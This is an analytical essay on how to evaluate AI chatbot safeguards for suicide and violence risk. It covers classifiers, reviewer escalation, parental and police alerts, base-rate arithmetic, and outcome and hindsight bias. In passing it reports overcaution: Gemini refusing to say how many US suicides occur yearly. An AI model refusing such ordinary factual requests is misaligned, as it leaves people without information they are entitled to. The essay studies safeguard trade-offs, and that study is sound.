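# Judging AI safeguards whose failures are rare, vivid and public

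## What these safeguards do and which of their results can be seen

A safeguard is any measure a company takes to stop its AI product or online platform from contributing to harm. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have safeguards for users who talk about killing themselves or attacking someone else. Social media companies have similar safeguards for the posts, pictures and videos that users upload. These measures include training an AI model how to reply, scanning conversations automatically, and reporting to the police.

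In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Hardly any of those conversations become public. The ones that do have mostly ended in a death or a lawsuit, and people judge the safeguards largely by them.

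### One message, stage by stage

Suppose a sixteen-year-old types into ChatGPT that he is done with everything and that his classmates will be sorry. He may be thinking of suicide or of hurting his classmates, or he may be writing song lyrics.

The first thing he sees is the model's reply, which is itself a safeguard. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond supportively to messages about self-harm and point the user to a helpline. Anthropic shapes Claude's replies through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts, and through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for appropriate answers.

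Companies disagree about how to answer prompts about self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares the large developers' public policies. According to the primer, when a prompt looks very likely to concern self-harm, Google's Gemini shows only crisis resources, while ChatGPT keeps talking and may suggest grounding exercises of the kind therapists use. Saltz and Leibowicz agree with clinicians who think that giving a phone number and saying nothing more can be poor care. Two safeguards can therefore both work as their makers intended and still treat the same person quite differently.

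A classifier is a small AI model that scans conversations while the main model replies and flags the ones that look dangerous. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break the model's safety training. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists other tools that run alongside them, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file with digital fingerprints of known harmful material. On Claude.ai, a flag brings up a crisis banner that directs the user to trained staff by phone, text or chat. Anthropic also offers a short safety plan that users can fill in themselves.

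Either of these automatic stages can fail, and OpenAI has described how. Its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT may give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later produce an answer that its training should have prevented. Classifiers sometimes rate a passage as less serious than it is. Some dangers show only in a pattern across several conversations. This is probably true of the boy's message, which could mean almost anything on its own.

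That ambiguity is why some flags go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for deeper investigation or find a breach of the rules. The next step depends a good deal on whom the user seems likely to hurt.

If the boy seems likely to hurt himself, OpenAI may tell a parent. Under the system introduced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent gets an email, text message or phone alert if reviewers find signs of acute distress. OpenAI later extended these notices to cases where it closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, July 2026) and to eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, August 2026).

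OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. When the automatic system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up in a worrying way.

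Both kinds of notice reach only people who set them up in advance. The trusted contact has to accept an invitation before the feature works. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the teenager's account at any time. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone in crisis might struggle to set up the trusted-contact feature.

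If the boy seems likely to hurt his classmates, OpenAI can ban him. It closes his account, looks for any others he has and tries to stop him from opening new ones, though he can appeal. OpenAI also announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would end some chats fixated on violence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). As a last stage, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The company changed how it draws that line after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

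AI companies have generally not reported suicide risk to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy, and in early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did. By then, OpenAI had said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent answered.

Content moderation on social media goes through much the same stages. Software compares uploads with known material and scores new posts, reviewers check the doubtful ones, and the platform can remove a post, show its author a helpline, close the account or contact the police. The main difference is at the first stage, where a social media company mostly judges what its users write, while a chatbot company is also responsible for its model's replies.

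### Four results and who sees them

At every stage, a case is either dangerous or harmless, and the safeguard either handles it properly or does not, which gives four possible results. A miss is a dangerous case that the safeguard fails to catch or handles badly. A false alarm is a harmless case that it treats as dangerous.

| Result | What happened | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger caught | The safeguard acted on a dangerous case | The user, the company and anyone it alerts; nobody sees a death that did not happen |
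| Danger missed | The safeguard failed to act, or acted badly, on a dangerous case | The public, if a death or attack follows and someone finds the conversation; nobody, if nothing follows |
| False alarm | The safeguard acted on a harmless case | Usually only the person it hits |
| Harmless case left alone | The safeguard did nothing, rightly | Nobody |

A death can make public a chatbot conversation that would otherwise have stayed private. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she had lived, the public would very likely not know about those conversations, whatever ChatGPT wrote in them. Even after a death, a conversation becomes public only if someone opens the chat history and decides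 to talk about it.

When nothing like that follows a miss, about the only way to see it is to stage it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering a single parent alert. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). If a real teenager's messages triggered no alert and the teenager felt better a week later, nobody would record a miss.

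Dangers that a safeguard catches occasionally become public, usually through a court case. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) relayed one such case from *USA Today* in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*. A 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, and within weeks he was describing plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, where an officer judged that they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Police arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

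Such detail is rare. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't tell how many of these referrals involved people like the man in Florida and how many involved people who had written something ugly and meant nothing by it.

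False alarms are even less visible. OpenAI wrote that, in notifying parents, it ["might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger"](OpenAI), but that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

The parent who receives a notice does not see the conversation, so they cannot tell from the notice alone whether the emergency is real or a mistake. A false alarm can also be a minor refusal. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a RAND study in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Someone refused that answer will probably look it up elsewhere.

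Whether a flag counts as a false alarm also depends on what it triggers. Anthropic designed its crisis banner to appear for fiction about suicide too, and its detection covers people who want to help a friend. A novelist who sees the banner loses a few seconds, but the same flag would be a serious error if it sent an officer to her home.

### The terms for judging a safeguard

The *base rate* is how often an event happens in a population in a given time, regardless of what the safeguard does. For example, countries had a base rate of suicide, measured as yearly suicides per 100,000 residents, long before chatbots existed.

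*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard flags. If ten users reveal a plan to kill themselves and the classifier flags nine, its sensitivity is 90%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard leaves alone. When Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.5 harmless test requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, the model refused 0.075% of them, so its specificity on that test was above 99.9%. A company can raise sensitivity by making the safeguard flag more readily, but this usually lowers specificity because more harmless songs and novels are flagged too.

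*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are dangerous, and it can be low even when experts do the flagging. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. As a forecast of death, the label "high risk" therefore has a precision of 3 or 4 percent. But many of the others were in real distress, and some may be alive because somebody acted, so they were not false alarms in the ordinary sense.

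The *denominator* is the number of people, conversations or views among which a count arose. OpenAI's 200 referrals lack one, and Rijo also complains that the company gave no baseline. Two hundred could be nearly all the credible threats on ChatGPT that quarter or a small fraction of them. Other published counts have the same gap. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, but that total alone does not show how much material the company failed to find. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which might supply some of the missing denominators.

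The hardest thing to establish is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the safeguard or with a different one. In the Florida case, it is whether the man would have attacked his former girlfriend if OpenAI had reported nothing. His guilty plea establishes that he threatened and stalked her, but neither the plea nor any other evidence from a single case can establish what would have happened next without the report.

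The publicly known results are therefore a biased sample. The public has a fair chance of hearing about a death that follows a miss, but almost no chance of hearing about one that a safeguard prevented. If a company halved its rate of misses while its number of users tripled, the public would hear of more deaths. A careless company with few users might never make the news. What evidence, then, would let us tell a good safeguard from a bad one?

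## What the arithmetic of rare events shows

Anyone who knows the base rate of suicide can work out a good deal about these safeguards with little more than school algebra, before looking at any cases. The answers are rough because some of the inputs are published estimates and others are plausible guesses. They are still good enough to rule out some tempting inferences, for instance that a detector must be bad if most of its alarms are false, or that a product must be safe if it has a clean test record.

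### How many flags are right

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% screens a million ChatGPT users in a week. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The classifier flags 1,425 of those users. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which adds 9,985 false alarms. Although its sensitivity and specificity are both high, only 1,425 of its 11,410 flags are correct, a precision of 12.5%, or about one in eight.

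The formula behind this is Bayes' rule:

*precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

When *prevalence*, the share of users who are in danger, is this low, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. A classifier that caught everyone in danger would have a precision of only 13%, while one that instead cut false alarms from 1% of harmless users to 0.1% would reach 59%. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

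The next example keeps the same accuracy but changes the target from signs of suicidal planning to death by suicide within the week. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the global rate for 2021 at 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people, as reported by the International Association for Suicide Prevention in *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). That was still the latest figure when WHO published *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), as the estimates for 2023 were not yet out. The 2021 rate is equivalent to about 0.17 per 100,000 in a week, or about 1,370 deaths among 800 million users. The classifier would catch 1,300 of those people and raise 8 million false alarms, so about one flag in 6,000 would be correct.

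Such a classifier could still be useful despite both figures, depending on what happens after it flags someone. The figures also don't describe OpenAI's real classifiers. A classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none were in danger, so OpenAI must have reached its own estimate of 0.15% either with a much more specific detector or by correcting for errors. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

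A classifier's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per user. If the classifier scans messages one at a time and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a novelist writing about suicide will set off the same error repeatedly. Even so, a specificity of 99% per message is very different from 99% per user, so a company's figure is of little use unless the company says which it measured.

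The same arithmetic shows why these systems work in stages. Across 800 million users, the imaginary classifier would produce about 9.1 million flags a week. At five minutes a flag, reading them all would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Suppose a second automatic check confirms 90% of the real cases and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. Per million users, that leaves about 1,280 correct flags and 500 false ones, so precision rises from 12.5% to 72%. But the system now misses about 220 of the 1,500 people in danger, up from 75. The gain is also only this large if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two checks may well misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

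### How well anyone can predict suicide

A sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 99% may be attainable for spotting explicit plans in a message, but it is far beyond what researchers have achieved in forecasting deaths.

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews the record of suicide prediction. Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies in 2017 and found that prediction had not improved in fifty years and that any single risk factor did only slightly better than chance. Clinicians combine risk factors, but this helps less than one might hope. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled 37 studies that did so for psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide, against 0.9% of the others. The grouping was therefore informative, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients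 who did had not been in a high-risk group.

Many researchers hoped that machine learning would do better, since an algorithm can weigh thousands of details in a health record. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 such models. Most had good overall accuracy, but their precision for suicide deaths was mostly 1% or less. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo et al., 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed a group of people over time, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. They missed more than half of the people who died, and did no better than the old paper questionnaires.

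Some of the earlier optimism came from study design. Researchers often compare equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, which sets the prevalence at 50%. Spittal and colleagues calculated what happens elsewhere to an algorithm that flags people who go on to suicide or self-harm ten times as often as people who do not, which is about the best average performance they found. In a half-and-half sample, its precision would be 91%. In more realistic groups it falls steeply:

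| Outcome and group | Share affected within a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Shorter forecasts produce even more false alarms for each correct prediction. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone, or a company deciding whether to wake a parent at midnight, wants to know about the next few days. But fewer people die in a week than in a year, so a flag is less likely to be correct. Teismann and colleagues calculated the ratio for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using the accuracy that Large and colleagues found. Each correct prediction comes with about 77 false alarms in a one-year forecast, 660 in a one-week forecast,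 and roughly 4,600 in a one-day forecast.

The algorithms can still rank people well by risk. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), Simon and colleagues scored visits to mental health specialists, and the top 5% of visits accounted for 48% of the later suicide deaths. A health service could reasonably use that ranking to decide where to put its staff. But only 0.26% of the patients in that top 5% died by suicide within 90 days, so predicting suicide for everyone in the group would have been wrong nearly every time.

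Chatbot safeguards might predict suicide better than the algorithms in these reviews, which mostly worked from health records, because what somebody types tonight could be much more informative than last year's hospital visit. But suppose ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the general rate, and everyone who dies this way reveals a plan to ChatGPT first. Those 1,370 people would be about one in 880 of the 1.2 million who show signs of planning each week. Even a classifier that recognised explicit planning without error would therefore be wrong more than 99.8% of the time if its flags were treated as predictions of death.

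Teismann and colleagues report that about 50 to 60% of suicidal people do not tell others, and that 11 to 17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. In some of the cases that look like the worst misses in hindsight, there may have been nothing for a safeguard to detect.

The paper concludes that clinicians should stop trying to predict suicide and instead respond to the patient's present distress. Under the English guideline on self-harm, clinicians likewise should not use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. This seems the right standard for chatbots too. A user who describes a suicide plan needs a careful reply whether or not he would have acted on it, and we can judge the reply without knowing which is true.

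### Deaths that would happen anyway

A product with hundreds of millions of users will have users who die by suicide, even if it has no effect on anyone. The expected number is a simple product:

*expected deaths = users × yearly rate × length of time in years*

For 800 million weekly users, that is 800,000,000 × 8.9/100,000 × 1/52, or roughly 1,400 deaths a week and 71,000 a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate in an interview in September 2025. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 (Fortune, 2025). The two estimates agree because the calculations are nearly the same (800 million users is about a tenth of the world's population), so neither confirms the other. Fortune described the 1,500 as people who may have spoken to ChatGPT and then killed themselves anyway, and Altman said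 that "we probably didn't save their lives". Both statements go further than the calculation, which counts every user who dies by suicide, including those who never discussed it with ChatGPT.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough to use directly. Figures for the other states, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, come from statistical models. A separate estimate, in *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021*, is 9.0 per 100,000, with a range of 8.3 to 9.6. That range alone moves the weekly figure between about 1,280 and 1,480. Who the users are matters more. IASP gives the global rate as 12.3 for men and 5.6 for women, so there would be about 1,900 suicides a week among 800 million men and about 860 among 800 million women. ChatGPT's users also differ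 from the world's population in age, country and income, and perhaps in how troubled they are.

A defender of the company could misuse this number by saying that a handful of lawsuits means nothing when 1,400 deaths a week are expected anyway, and a critic could misuse it by calling 1,400 dead users a week a scandal. Techdirt's opinion piece *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes a more careful version of the defence. It argues that people in distress look for someone to talk to and many now find a chatbot, so using one before a death does not show that it caused the death. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was harmless either.

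Suppose ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%. That would be a catastrophe, causing about 70 extra deaths a week, or more than 3,500 a year. But it would be hard to detect, because the weekly total would rise from about 1,370 to 1,440, which is well within the uncertainty about how many deaths to expect given ChatGPT's mix of users. If ChatGPT prevented 70 deaths a week, that would be just as hard to detect. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how many of these particular people would have died without ChatGPT. Chance matters less, since over a year it would shift a total of 71,000 by only a few hundred. Even a perfect count of the difference would be a net figure, and a net effect of zero could mean that a chatbot pushed 500 people towards suicide and talked 500 others out of it.

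So the coincidence figure is useful mainly for rebutting the inference from "he used ChatGPT" to "ChatGPT killed him". Showing causation requires more evidence, such as what the chatbot wrote or how similar people fared without it.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and the model handles every one of them properly. How often might it still fail?

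If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5%, and treat anything higher as ruled out. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, very nearly,

*p = 3/n*

By the *rule of three*, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 tests with no failures. Among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that rate would mean 3,600 badly handled cases.

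The developer would need about 360,000 conversations without a failure to bring the 3,600 down to ten. One failure in the original 1,000 would raise the upper limit to 0.47%, or nearly 5,700 people.

The 3,600 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true number might be zero, and a badly handled conversation rarely ends in a death. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the developer drew them at random from real users' conversations. Neither is usually true. If testers write twenty scenarios and fifty versions of each, they have 1,000 conversations but perhaps only twenty independent trials, and twenty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

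Test conversations also tend to be harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI picks examples that are likely to go wrong, and notes that its error rates on them do not represent average traffic. A model could do much better with real users than the limit suggests. It could also do worse, because real users get into situations that no tester thought of. The rule of three accounts for chance in sampling, but not for test conversations that differ systematically from real ones.

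### How many deaths a trial needs

The direct way to learn whether a safeguard prevents deaths is to run a trial that gives it to one large group, withholds it from another, and compares the number of deaths. Each group is called an *arm*. If the safeguard cuts suicides by 10%, how large must the arms be to detect this effect?

Call the expected number of deaths without the safeguard *D*. With it, the number is 0.9*D*, so the difference to detect is 0.1*D*. Chance makes each count vary by roughly its own square root, and the difference between the two counts varies by √(*D* + 0.9*D*), or √(1.9*D*). Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. That requires a true difference about 2.8 times as large as the chance variation:

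*0.1D = 2.8 × √(1.9D), so D ≈ 1,490*

At 8.9 suicides per 100,000 a year, it takes nearly 17 million person-years in each arm to observe that many deaths. (One person-year is one person followed for one year.) The requirement changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| True fall in suicides | Deaths needed in the arm without the safeguard | Person-years in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 0.5 million |
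| 20% | 350 | 4 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 17 million |
| 5% | 6,120 | 69 million |

The lower rows are probably the realistic ones. A chatbot safeguard can only help people whose messages show some sign of risk. If half of the users who die never mention suicide to the chatbot, a 10% fall in deaths overall requires a 20% fall among the rest, which would be a large effect for a banner and a careful reply.

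An ordinary clinical trial could not reach seventeen million person-years, but if OpenAI split ChatGPT's 800 million users into two equal arms, it would reach the required number in about fifteen days. However, it could not measure the outcome, because a chatbot company generally has no way of knowing which of its users have died. It would also have to withhold a suicide safeguard from 400 million people, which would be hard to defend. Comparing two versions of a safeguard would be easier to defend, but the difference between them would presumably be smaller, and halving the effect quadruples the number of deaths the trial would need to observe.

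Researchers can reduce the number of person-years they need by studying people at higher risk. Teismann and colleagues cite a rate of 484 suicides per 100,000 in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital. At that rate, a trial would need about 310,000 person-years per arm. Researchers can also count suicide attempts. WHO suggests that there may be more than 20 attempts for every death, which would lower the requirement in the general population to around 840,000 person-years per arm. A third option is to measure a *surrogate outcome*, an easily observed substitute for the outcome that matters, such as a click on a helpline link. Each of these methods increases statistical power by changing the question. A safeguard that works for recently discharged patients may do nothing for teenagers, and more clicks may not mean fewer deaths.

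The calculation matters most for small trials. In a trial with 100,000 people in each arm for a year, a safeguard that cuts suicides by 10% would reduce the expected number of deaths from about nine to about eight. If the researchers then report "no significant difference in deaths", they have learned almost nothing about whether the safeguard works, and journalists would be wrong to write headlines that it failed.

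### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

If most flags are false alarms, should a company act on them at all? It depends on how much good a right alarm does and how much harm a false one does. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person really is in danger, *B* the benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the cost of acting if they are not. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

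*p > C/(B + C)*

Suppose the classifier whose flags are right one time in eight triggers a helpline message. Showing the message to someone who isn't in danger causes 1 unit of annoyance, and showing it to someone who is does 100 units of good on average. The message then does more good than harm if the chance that the user is in danger is above 1/101, or about 1%. For a flagged user, that chance is 12.5%. For every eight flags, the company causes an average of 7 units of annoyance and does 100 units of good.

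Sending the police to somebody's home requires stronger evidence. Suppose a justified visit does 1,000 units of good, ten times as much as the message. An unjustified one can frighten a family, put a healthy person in a psychiatric ward, and teach the user never to confide in anyone again. If we count that harm as 250 units, the threshold is 20%, and flags that are right 12.5% of the time fall short of it. On average, one visit in eight would be justified, so eight visits would do 1,000 units of good and 1,750 of harm. The same evidence about the same person can therefore justify a message but not a visit.

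These weights are made up, and no formula can supply the right ones. *B* is easy to get wrong. It is the good that the action does on average, including the times when it changes nothing, and not the value of a life. If a helpline message helped only a tenth as often as its designers believed, its threshold would rise from about 1% to 9%. The weights also depend on whose interests count. A false alarm burdens the user, while a miss may get the company sued, so a company that thinks mainly of lawsuits will raise more alarms than its users would choose. And *C* may not stay constant. The thousandth needless banner could do more harm than the first if people have learned to ignore banners by then.

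Psychiatrists are having much the same argument about prediction models. Spittal and colleagues think the algorithms are too inaccurate either to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply to earlier critics that whether a precision is too low depends on what the prediction is for. They cite *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, in which Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated how accurate a model would have to be to repay its cost in American primary care. A precision of 0.07% for suicide deaths was enough for safety planning and follow-up phone calls, while a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required 0.2%.

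Those thresholds are very low. The 0.1% precision that Spittal and colleagues calculated for the general population, and took as a sign of failure, falls between them, though the comparison is loose because the populations differ. Spittal and colleagues know of the cost calculations but object that an algorithm with a sensitivity below 50% misses more of the people who will die than it identifies, and that many of those it misses would have benefited from the same help. This is a good objection to rationing therapy by algorithm. It has less force against a helpline message, which costs so little that a company can show it to nearly anyone who might need it.

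Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that such a threshold requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that among people given a 10% risk, about 10% really are in danger. A model can rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk fivefold, and a company applying the formula to its output would then send out far too many alarms. Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration. They also admit that, as of 2024, they knew of no study that had tested the most important question, whether using a suicide prediction model in practice leaves patients better off.

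## Experiments on how people judge after seeing a bad outcome

The formula for acting on a flag uses the probability that the user was in danger, given what was known at the time. But when a safeguard fails in public, people usually estimate that probability after a death. Psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome changes such estimates for fifty years. Hardly any of their experiments involved chatbots (most were about topics such as surgery, floods or charity), so applying them to safeguards takes some guesswork. Some of the best-known findings have also replicated poorly.

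### The same decision with two endings

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when the outcome reveals nothing new about how the person decided. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated that decision twice, at widely separated points in the questionnaire, once in a version where the operation succeeded and once where the man died. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.7 points higher after a good outcome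 than after a bad one.

The students knew everything the physician knew, so the death should not have changed their ratings. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still rated the successes higher.

The students may have suspected that the physician had made a mistake, so Baron and Hershey also tried gambles settled by a roulette wheel, where only chance decides the outcome. Forty students rated a man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

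Later studies have found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending, as a newspaper reader would. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, shows the same pattern twice (1.66 after a success against 0.88 after a failure, and 1.64 against 1.04), even though the failed operation in that survey apparently carried a lower risk of death, 2% instead of 8%.

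Unlike the original students, most people in the replication thought that outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said they should not, and they showed the bias too. After the failure, the physician's decision still scored 0.45, which means people rated going ahead as slightly better than not. So people may give a decision-maker less credit after a bad outcome without finding the decision indefensible. The evidence is weaker for moral judgement. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that outcomes due to chance change how ethical a decision seems, but the main test in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm it.

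A chatbot company's equivalent of the operation is a rule, such as showing a helpline message to users who write ambiguous things about death and alerting nobody. If that rule is right for 10,000 such users, it was also right for the one who died, unless something in his messages distinguished him from the others.

### Looking back at a risk that came true

The questionnaire in the heart case stated the odds, but people judging real cases have to estimate them, which leaves room for *hindsight bias*. This is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more likely beforehand than it seemed at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, and most did not realise that knowing it had affected their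 judgment. They also overestimated how much other people had been able to foresee.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and successfully replicated the effect, at 0.60 standard deviations. The first failure, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The second is by Pinto (2024). Both studies looked at depressive symptoms and report their results in nearly the same words, so they may well use the same data. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper in which Blank and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

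The evidence on legal liability is more consistent and closer to our subject. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour tape with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so it was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% wanted to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, with instructions to judge by what the city could have known when it decided, and 57% held the city liable.

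With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. A trial may also prompt people to look for someone to blame, while a planning meeting does not. But other researchers have found similar results. According to The Jury Expert, Hastie and colleagues found that people put the chance of an accident at 34% in foresight and 59% in hindsight. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which professional judges made the same mistake.

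Kamin and Rachlinski admit that the planning group might be the one in error, because people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet. If so, the staff who design safeguards could be the ones who need correcting. Either way, most people can find it negligent to have skipped a precaution that most people would have rejected beforehand. Anyone who now reviews OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting is in the trial group's position.

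Warning people about hindsight did not help in this experiment. The judge on the tape told some of the trial group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. Of those who heard this warning, 56% held the city liable, against 58% of those who did not. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the methods that had some success in earlier experiments made people actually write down reasons why things could have turned out differently.

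A more reliable method is to hide the outcome from the people judging. This is hard in court, because jurors in a flood case can infer from the trial that the flood happened. It should be easier in a review of a safeguard. An auditor could mix the messages of a user who died with those of thirty similar users who did not, and ask clinicians which cases they would have escalated. If they would have escalated all thirty-one, or none, the death is a poor guide to whether the reviewers made a mistake.

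### Memorable deaths and named victims

People also judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, people listened to lists of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

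In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge how common different causes of death were. Participants thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed roughly fifteen times as many. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma.

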